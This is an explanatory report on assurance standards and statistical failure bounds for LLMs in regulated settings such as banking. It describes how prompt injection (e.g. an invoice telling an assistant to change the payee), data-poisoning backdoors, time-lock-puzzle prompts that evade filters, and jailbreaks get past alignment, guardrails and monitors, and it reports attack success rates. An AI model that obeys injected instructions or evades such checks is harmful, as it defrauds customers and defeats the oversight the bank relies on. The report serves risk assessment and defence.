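# Assurance standards and bounded failure guarantees for large language models in regulated sectors

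## What a bounded failure guarantee is

Banks, hospitals, insurers and other regulated organisations use large language models (LLMs), which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to answer customers, summarise records and sometimes start actions such as payments. Developers have many ways of making LLM failures rarer. A bounded failure guarantee is the stronger claim that a named failure cannot happen, or happens no more often than a stated limit, under stated conditions and with stated confidence. The US aviation regulator has set numerical limits of this kind on system failures since 1982. The usual evidence for LLMs is a benchmark score, but *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that such scores summarise behaviour on selected tasks and do not measure reliability, which is the probability of failure-free service in future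 use under stated conditions.

A bank might deploy an LLM-based assistant that reads customers' messages and attached documents, answers questions about accounts and fees, and can prepare payments.

### How the assistant produces an answer

The model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the step until it draws an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question generally produces different text on different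 occasions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 tokens, so nobody can check that none is harmful by examining them all.

Developers and deployers steer this process with alignment training, system prompts and guardrails. Alignment training is further training that makes a model more likely to give preferred answers and less likely to give unwanted ones. A system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, which the software places before the user's message in the model's input; the bank's might forbid investment advice. A guardrail is a filter or classifier that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks or changes some of them. All of these can make failures rarer, but reducing the failure rate does not establish a known limit on it. Nazeri and colleagues note that a small probability of unwanted responses remains even after alignment training.

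### The parts of a guarantee

A usable guarantee has six parts: the failure event, the limit, the confidence, the operational profile, the assumed adversary and the system version. Zhao gives an example for a system similar to the bank assistant, a customer-support LLM that answers billing questions and cannot change accounts. The provider accepts a release only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations contain a serious failure. The numbers are hypothetical, but the form of the claim is useful.

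A bounded failure guarantee starts by defining failure, because everything else in it depends on that definition. In Zhao's example, a serious failure is materially incorrect advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false claim to have resolved the dispute. The guarantee also needs a fixed unit of counting. Zhao counts conversations, each of which ends with an answer, an escalation, abandonment or a preset cap on its length. The unit matters because a 0.1% failure rate per message becomes roughly 1% per conversation if conversations run to ten messages and failures occur independently. Someone also has to judge each outcome, and Zhao keeps that judgement separate from the failure itself because human reviewers disagree and LLM judges have biases.

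The limit is the highest failure rate that the buyer will tolerate, and the confidence describes how well the test results support the claim that the true rate is within that limit. Suppose tests of the billing assistant give an estimated failure rate of 1.8%, which is below the 2.5% limit. A finite test can underestimate the true rate by chance, so the figure to compare with the limit is the confidence bound. This is an upper bound on the unknown failure rate, computed from the test results, that holds with a stated confidence. In Zhao's example the 95% bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support acceptance, but it does not prove that the true rate exceeds 2.5% either.

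The operational profile is the mix of inputs and users that a system meets in actual use. For a simple program that always gives the same response to the same input, Zhao writes the probability of failure as a sum over all possible demands x:

probability of failure = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the share of demands that take the form x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not. For an LLM, whose answers to the same input can vary, F(x) is a probability between 0 and 1. One system can have quite different failure rates for different users because their demands differ. In work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that Zhao cites, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a bank's traffic resembled the easier test and one tenth the harder, the model would fail about 13% of the time. With the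 proportions reversed, it would fail about 41%. A usage log is the obvious source for the real mix. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which covers workflows that combine several LLMs, sorts logged demands into groups of similar difficulty and allows for uncertainty about the mix when the log is short.

A profile drawn from ordinary traffic leaves out people who are trying to make the system fail. As Zhao points out, attackers adapt their inputs to the defences, so the risk they pose need not follow any rate measured on sampled conversations. A guarantee therefore has to name the adversary it covers, or state that it covers none. An attacker who can only type messages to the assistant is a lesser threat than one who can also alter the documents it reads or the data behind it. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) counts gusts,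 lightning and bird strikes among the external events in a safety analysis, but excludes sabotage.

The last part is the version, which for an LLM service includes the model's weights, the system prompt, the sampling settings, the document store, the filters and the rules for routing requests. Small changes can matter. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens. They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

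A full claim for the bank assistant might then read: "With 95% confidence, no more than 0.1% of retail customers' conversations about fees contain a wrong amount. This applies to the current release and settings, and to the mix of questions logged over the past three months. It does not cover deliberate manipulation."

### Three things called assurance

Suppliers and auditors use "assurance" loosely. *Mind the Gap*, an undated overview of assurance for AI, applies it to ways of measuring the quality, reliability and trustworthiness of products, services, organisations and professionals. A buyer needs to know whether a supplier is offering a property enforced in every case, a statistical limit on the failure rate, or evidence that a good process was in place.

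An enforced property holds for every input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its strictest form, a formal proof that a system will always meet its specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world around it. The bank can use a less strict form by installing an action monitor, which is ordinary software outside the model that checks each action before the bank carries it out. If the monitor is programmed to stop any payment that the customer has not confirmed on a separate screen, no unconfirmed payment will go out, whatever text the model produces, provided that the monitor works correctly and every payment passes through it. This does not guarantee that a payment is for the right amount, because customers can confirm a payment that contains a mistake.

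A statistical limit is a bound on how often something goes wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it alongside the enforced property, as the goal of building systems that meet their specification with a guaranteed probability. A buyer can use the limit to forecast losses, set aside money and decide how many staff should handle complaints, but not to draw conclusions about a particular answer. The limit also stops applying when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate in the same conditions is then probably below one in a million miles. But if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the inference may no longer hold.

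Process evidence describes how a supplier developed its product. The FAA calls this development assurance, meaning planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA accepts it for complex systems because nobody can test all their states, and requires more rigorous work where a malfunction would be more severe. Functional-safety standards treat software in a similar way. A buyer can conclude from such evidence that competent people looked for mistakes systematically, but cannot work out how often the product will fail. Two suppliers with the same certificate may sell products that fail at very different rates.

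### What numerical targets look like

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep equipment safe, such as the circuit that shuts a valve when pressure in a pipe gets too high. It sets a range of tolerable failure rates for a safety function at each of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure is the average probability of dangerous failure per demand if the function acts only on occasional demand, and dangerous failures per hour if it works continuously. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the per-demand ranges.

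| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 3 function that acts on demand fails dangerously on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Figures like this rest on assumptions, even for hardware that engineers understand well. The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group, works through an example of a pressure-protection function with redundant sensors, processors and valves. A first calculation gives one dangerous failure in 777 demands. A larger allowance for faults that disable redundant sensors and input modules together changes this to one in 717. Also allowing for hidden faults that routine tests miss changes it to one in 295. The design is unchanged and stays within SIL 2, but the expected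 number of dangerous failures more than doubles between the first calculation and the last.

Aviation's best-known target is stricter. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and expects its average probability to be on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the objective became fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each was allotted a hundredth of that total, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

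In addition to a numerical target, the FAA requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe. It treats a calculation that meets the target as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

If the bank's assistant handles one million conversations a month and fails in 0.1% of them, it fails 1,000 times a month. The per-demand scale, which puts 0.1% on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, is for functions that seldom have to act. The assistant is in constant use, so the hourly scale fits it better. A thousand failures a month is about 1.4 an hour, more than 100,000 times the upper limit for SIL 1. The comparison is loose, because SILs count only dangerous failures and most wrong answers at a bank are not dangerous. Still, if just one failure in 10,000 did serious harm, the hourly rate of harmful failures would be over ten times too high for SIL 1.

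### Four failure classes

A thousand wrong branch opening hours are a nuisance, while a thousand misdirected payments are a scandal. The failures differ in cause as well as in cost. A failure class is a group of failures with the same cause, which therefore call for the same kind of evidence. The bank assistant is exposed to four:

- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them. An invoice that a customer uploads might contain a line telling the assistant to change the payee.
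- Hallucination: the model states something false or unsupported as though it were fact, such as a fee waiver that the bank does not offer.
- Non-determinism: the same input produces different outputs on different occasions, so that two customers in identical circumstances get different answers about an overdraft.
- Data poisoning: an attacker plants material in the data from which the model learns or in the documents it consults, and so changes its later behaviour.

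A single failure rate suits hallucination best, because a sample of ordinary customer conversations can put a limit on the share of answers that are false. The same sample is nearly useless against prompt injection, because ten thousand ordinary conversations may contain no attack, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can send it as often as the bank's systems allow. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day.

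A single figure also does not capture non-determinism, because a test that puts each question once cannot show how much the answers vary. The bank has to repeat questions and decide how much variation counts as a failure, since two differently worded answers may both be correct. Data poisoning can create a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that may stay hidden until a particular trigger appears. Dalrymple and colleagues mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who does not know the trigger. A tester would expect to measure a failure rate of zero both for a clean model and for one with such a backdoor.

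If all four classes had limits over the same conversations, the bank could add them to get a safe but pessimistic limit on the total. Prompt injection and data poisoning have no such limit, because their frequency depends on what an attacker decides to do.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards is riskier still. If two redundant components fail independently, each at most once in n cases, Dalrymple and colleagues put their combined failure rate at no more than one in n². A bank that uses a second copy of the same model to check the first cannot assume independence. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) identifies a shared model as a reason that failures in different layers of a system tend to occur together, and a hidden instruction that gets past one copy may well get past the other. If each copy misses 1% of bad payments,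 the pair would miss one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in 100 if both always missed the same payments. The FAA counts failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other.

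## Why alignment training, system prompts and guardrails do not bound behaviour

Alignment training changes the model, a system prompt changes its input, and guardrails check its input and output. A bank should use all three, but *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) concludes that such methods mainly reduce risk as measured in tests and do not provide enforceable guarantees.

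### Alignment training

After its initial training, a model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, including false and dangerous ways. The best-known form of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers and mark the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences as a score, called the reward, and then adjust the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and developers then train it on the results.

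Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With that penalty, the ideal result of training has a simple form. For a given prompt, the new probability of an answer y is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y · exp(r(y)/λ)

Here r(y) is the reward, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled to add up to one. The exponential is never zero, so an answer that was possible before training stays possible afterwards. Suppose the bank's assistant promised a non-existent fee waiver in one answer in 100 before training, and this answer's reward is 10λ lower than that of the alternatives. Training then cuts its probability to about one in two million.

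That result holds for one prompt, and only if the reward model scores the answers correctly. Real training only approximates the ideal form. It also covers few of the situations that matter, because alignment data, as Ramnauth and colleagues point out, sample an effectively unbounded range of conversations very sparsely. The model's behaviour elsewhere depends on how well its training generalises, which the formula does not quantify. Training harder also has a drawback, because models that refuse more of the dangerous requests often refuse more of the legitimate ones.

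### System prompts

The model computes each token from the bank's instructions, the customer's message and any attached document together. An instruction such as "never discuss investments" makes sentences about investments less likely, while a customer's persistent questions about shares make them more likely. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt more weight than the customer's text, but that weight is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model checks the finished answer against the instruction.

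Ramnauth and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording or order can produce quite different answers, and that the effect of instructions can fade over a long conversation. They give the example of a mental-health assistant told to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm. It may fail to do so consistently if the signs build up over several messages.

System cards, in which developers report their tests of a model, show that system prompts do help. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5 model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat service than with no system prompt, which is how a bank that connects to the model directly would start. In tests of Claude Mythos 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely fixed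 the problem by changing the system prompt while it worked on the training of later models. Such a quick fix is useful, but another change to the prompt's wording can undo it.

Deployers who need to guarantee the format of an answer can use constrained decoding. At each step, this software rules out every token that would break the format. As Ramnauth and colleagues explain, it can guarantee syntactically valid output. The bank could use it to ensure that a fee always appears as a number in a fixed field, though the number might still be wrong.

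### Behaviours that alignment leaves possible

A behaviour with a probability of one in two million on one prompt may be far more likely on another, and an attacker can choose the prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can trigger any behaviour that still has a non-zero probability after alignment.

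They give every sentence a score for a behaviour such as honesty, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then treat the model's probability distribution over text, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

α is the weight of the bad part before anyone enters a prompt, and alignment makes it small. A prompt changes this weight, because the model's continuation depends on what kind of text it appears to be continuing. If an attacker writes sentences typical of P₋, each one raises the odds of the bad part. Suppose that α is one in a million and each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148 (e⁵). After three sentences, the odds are about three to one in favour of the bad part.

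In the theorem, β stands for the exponent, which is 5 in this example. It measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart from one more sentence of bad text. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that pushes the average score of the model's output below γ + ε. Here γ is a negative score that the bad part never exceeds on average, and ε is a margin that the attacker can make as small as desired. Because α enters through its logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer lengthens the attack by only 6.9/β sentences, or about one and a half sentences when β is 5.

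The theorem assumes that the model is a mixture with some weight on a bad part, that this part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the text gets. If training removed a behaviour completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply, but this would be hard to establish by sampling. Wolf and colleagues estimate that α is between about one in 65 million and one in 10 trillion for Meta's Llama models, so ordinary tests would probably never show the behaviour. Across their estimated ranges of α and β, the formula gives attacks of one to seven sentences for a margin of 0.1.

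Under some further assumptions, a similar theorem covers system prompts. The length of the attack then grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, so the instructions make the attack harder but do not prevent it. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log n to the bracketed expression in the formula.

Wolf and colleagues also tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an aligned model. They could not extract its bad part, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's sentences as prompts. The aligned model began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, as their fitted curve predicted, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated that β was five times higher for the aligned model than for the original. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

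The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it used a stand-in for the bad part and a model that is now three years old. Nobody has shown that current models satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and Wolf and colleagues present the split into two parts as one possible way to model an LLM. The later paper *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) instead works out the best possible trade-off between gaining reward and staying close to the original model, and finds that a method based on picking the best of several answers comes close to it. This result limits the reward that alignment can achieve, but a model with a high average reward can still give a few very bad answers.

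### Guardrails and their errors

A guardrail can stop a bad answer regardless of why the model produced it. Ramnauth and colleagues give OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard as typical examples. Both classify prompts and answers into preset categories, such as hate speech or self-harm, and block or flag violations. These classifiers learned from a finite set of labelled examples, so their coverage of subtle harms and of many languages can be incomplete.

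Some of a bank's most expensive failures may not belong to any of the guardrail categories. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that wrong financial or medical advice can sound plausible and contain no banned words. They work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this field, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but the observation is easy to confirm, since a sentence like "Your overdraft is free until March" looks equally harmless whether it is true or false.

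A classifier also has to trade missed failures against false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of the assistant's one million monthly conversations contain a wrong answer, and that a guardrail catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Fifty wrong answers still get through, and the guardrail blocks 9,990 good conversations. A stricter threshold would catch more wrong answers but also block more good conversations. A better classifier could reduce both errors, but whether any classifier could eliminate both depends on the rule it has to enforce.

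### When an exact guard can exist

Amer, Kinczel and Long make this precise in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (preprint, November 2026). They define a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a guard as an algorithm that takes a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in finitely many steps, whether the policy forbids it. By their Theorem 1, if a model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists for it if and only if the policy is decidable.

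If the policy is decidable, the guard can run the algorithm that decides it. Conversely, if an exact guard exists, an algorithm can use it to decide whether any text w is forbidden. The guard needs a prompt as well as an output, so the algorithm first tries every combination of prompt and random seed in turn until the model produces w. This search must end because the model can produce every text. The algorithm then gives the guard w and the prompt that led to it. Since the guard is exact, it blocks w if w is forbidden and passes it otherwise. An undecidable policy therefore has no exact guard.

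For an undecidable policy, every guard errs on infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and get an exact guard, which cannot exist for an undecidable policy. By the same reasoning, a guard that lets no forbidden text through must block infinitely many permitted texts. Using a more capable LLM as the guard does not avoid this, because an LLM is also an algorithm.

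A simple program can always determine, in one pass, whether a text contains any phrase on a banned list, so a bank can block the exact words "guaranteed return". The model's output can still contain the same promise in other words.

"Never give false advice" is much harder to enforce. Amer and colleagues consider a policy that forbids every false statement about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers and permits every true one. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this policy. Enforcing a ban on all false statements would require deciding these statements too, so that ban is also undecidable. Narrower bans can be decidable, such as a rule that the fee in a fixed field must match the bank's price list. Real advice is also hard to check because its soundness may depend on the customer's income or plans, which appear nowhere in the text.

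The theorem does not strictly apply to the bank's assistant, because its answers have a maximum length. The assistant therefore has finitely many possible outputs, and a table with the right verdict for each would in principle be an exact guard. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce these guards for every maximum length. Their proof does not rule out building the guard for one particular length, but nobody could fill in a table for 10⁵⁰⁰ token sequences, so in practice the bank still has to rely on a classifier that makes mistakes.

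Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule forbidding outputs because of their meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given adversary. This fits the six-part guarantee well. They also prove a parallel theorem for action monitors, which can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly if they see and can stop every action.

### The cost of filtering

An exact guard may exist but be too slow to use. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues study filters that run significantly faster than the model they protect. They consider this the realistic case because anyone with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use that filter instead of the model.

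Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that the sender can produce quickly but nobody can read without a long computation. The best-known version requires the reader to square a number repeatedly, and cryptographers believe that doing the steps in parallel cannot speed this up. An attacker puts a harmful request into such a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in what looks like an ordinary prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

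Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a second source of prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. They also show that filtering outputs can fail even when the filter runs for longer than the model, if harmfulness is hard to recognise. Their example, which a bank would want to catch, is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

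These are existence proofs, and the main one requires a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds inside. Ball and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses which looked artificial have often led to real attacks. They mention the theft of over $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Their results give the bank a reason to be wary of putting a filter that uses little compute in front of a powerful model, because anything the model can decode and the filter cannot could get past the filter. The results do not show that the filters on sale today are bad.

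### Stacking guardrails

A common response to one leaky filter is to add another. For two filters that each miss 1% of bad cases, the joint rate lies between the 0.01% of independent errors and the 1% of identical ones. A standard formula shows where:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses. φ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

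In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured such correlations in software that checks the actions of AI agents, which are LLM-based systems that can run commands and use other programs. Yang compared 174 fixed text-matching rules with four LLM judges, which read each proposed action and give a verdict. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

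The correlation between the two judges is about 0.43. If the two 1% filters were equally correlated, they would both miss 0.44%, which is 44 times the 0.01% a supplier would claim by multiplying their miss rates.

The judges came from more than one vendor, so buying the second filter from another company may not make its errors independent. Some cases are hard for every judge, and Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the correlation to this shared difficulty, depending on the method, but could not establish what causes the rest. A filter's own accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with referrals to a human counted as misses, but it caught nothing that had got past any combination of three judges.

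The good result for rules combined with a judge needs some caution because the developers had tuned the rules on part of the test data. On a dataset from another source, the rules missed 52.9%. The test also didn't include attackers who adapted to the filters. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that every safeguard in a deployed system sees the same prompt, so testers should check whether the safeguards fail on the same prompt.

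### Measured failure rates with the controls on

Developers' figures for plainly harmful requests are fairly good. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 failed to give harmless responses to 1.24% of requests that broke its rules, down from 2.73% for Claude Opus 4. The newer model wrongly refused 0.08% of harmless requests. But in September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although safety instructions in the system prompt improved its results. A bank that measured one model's failure rate could therefore not assume that the next model would do at least as well.

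Failure rates are higher when testers use jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that its flagship model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI adds classifiers and later detection of misuse, so the failure rate for the whole system may well be lower than the model's 8.5%.

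Guardrails can greatly reduce the success of prompt injection. The news site VentureBeat cites Anthropic's May 2026 system card for tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, which reads and operates web pages for a user. Attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, none succeeded in any of 129 test environments. Results also depend heavily on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attackers typed instructions directly and higher rates when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content.

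A success rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and over 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some targets resist repeated attacks better than others, so the bank has to measure the risk from a persistent attacker rather than calculate it from the rate for one attempt. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 57.1% by the 200th attempt with safeguards and 78.6% without them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts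 even without safeguards.

These figures come from tests of varying difficulty, and mostly from the companies that sell the models. They cannot be used to rank the products, and none measures how often a model would fail with a bank's own customers. A clarification to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that the absence of observed failures in the card's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

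### When a low measured rate is enough

The theorems do not rule out effective guardrails. Amer and colleagues stress that their result counts texts and sets no lower limit on the average error. They also prove that, for any policy and any fixed distribution of outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes. Such a guard has a finite list of permitted texts that covers nearly everything the model is likely to produce, and it blocks the rest. Nobody could compile that list for a general assistant, but its existence shows that the average error can be tiny even when the policy is undecidable. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not set a minimum failure rate for ordinary customers either, since they seldom write the prompts it describes.

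For low-stakes uses, a low measured error rate is often enough. If a bank's assistant gives the wrong opening hours in one conversation in 1,000, some customers will make a wasted trip and the bank can apologise. The bank can compare that rate with its call centre's error rate and accept the risk, as long as it keeps measuring and nobody gains from causing the error.

Payments are different because attackers gain money when they succeed. According to Amer and colleagues, the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses that come from attackers, times their chance of success, times the loss from each success. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 comes from an attacker, 5% of these attacks succeed, and each success costs the bank £2,000. The bank then loses at least 10p per conversation on average, or £100,000 a month if it handles a million conversations a month, even if the guardrail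 never makes a mistake with an honest customer. If the attacks are profitable, attackers will send more of them.

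## What testing can prove about a failure rate

The lowest failure rate a bank can claim from testing depends on how many conversations it tests. The claim holds only if those conversations resemble real use and someone judges them correctly.

### Tests without failures

Suppose the bank draws n conversations at random from its traffic, checks each one and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and failures occur independently, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

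(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A test of 3,000 conversations with no failures therefore gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate.

The 95% means that if the bank used this method on many systems, the bound would be too low for at most about one in 20 of them. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant fails less than 0.1% of the time. Calculating that chance requires an assumption about the likely failure rate before seeing the test results.

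In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to a system in which an LLM translates plain-language descriptions into SysMLv2, a formal language for engineering designs. A conventional program checks each draft and lists its errors, and the model revises the draft until none remain. The team ran 151 prompts on each of four models, 604 cases in total. Only 51% of first drafts passed the check, but all 604 cases eventually passed, which gives a 95% bound of 0.495% on the failure rate. The researchers restrict this figure to similar prompts and the same set-up. It also covers only what the program checks, so a design that passes may still describe the wrong system.

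A buyer should ask whether a supplier's bound is one-sided, like this one. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends. This replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 3.7, so 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.12%.

### How many tests a limit needs

The same equation gives the number of tests the bank needs for a chosen limit at 95% confidence. The last column shows how many it needs if one test fails.

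| Limit on the failure rate | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% (least strict end of SIL 4) | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 0.001% (strictest end of SIL 4) | 299,572 | 474,385 |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many tests. A bank can generate 300,000 test conversations quickly by running many copies of the LLM at once, but judging them takes much longer. At five minutes per conversation, human reviewers would need about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person. The 0.1% limit requires about 250 hours of review, which a bank can easily manage.

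One failure among 2,995 tests raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%, and a second raises it to 0.21%. The bank can allow for one failure and still establish a bound of 0.1% by running 4,742 tests, but it has to choose that plan before it starts. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure and only then decides to continue to 4,742. An assistant that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would have a 7.6% chance of passing this two-step procedure, rather than the 5% the bank assumes. Correcting the fault and repeating the same tests would be worse, because the bank would have tuned the assistant to the test set.

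### When some tests fail

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. For x failures in n independent tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k from 0 to x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing x failures or fewer if the true rate is p. When x = 0, only the first term remains, which gives the equation for a clean run.

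In Zhao's billing example, 12 failures in 670 independent conversations would give the estimated failure rate of 1.8% and the upper bound of 2.9%, which exceeded the limit. Twenty-seven failures in 1,500 independent conversations would give the same estimate, but the upper bound would be just below 2.5%. A larger test might therefore have justified accepting the same assistant.

A similar equation gives a lower bound, which is zero if no test fails. Sampling alone then cannot show whether a failure is impossible or merely rare. Nazeri and colleagues found a way to prove that some rare failures are possible. They treat all the answers to one prompt as a tree in which each branch adds a token with a known probability. Once a partial answer is harmful, they count every continuation of it as harmful. They then add up the probabilities of the separate harmful branches they have found, which gives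 a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer to that prompt. This bound is certain if they classify the answers correctly, no matter how they found the branches.

To find harmful branches quickly, the search favours probable branches where the model's internal activations point in a direction associated with harmful text. This direction is the difference between the average activations on 64 harmful answers and on 64 harmless ones.

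In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, was asked for the ingredients of a bomb. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave upper bounds on their probability of between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the settings. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the tree search proved that the probability was at least six in ten million at its best setting. The true value could lie anywhere between these bounds, which are almost five powers of ten apart. The upper bounds are so high partly because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about 70 to 95 answers, a range inferred from the formula for the bound.

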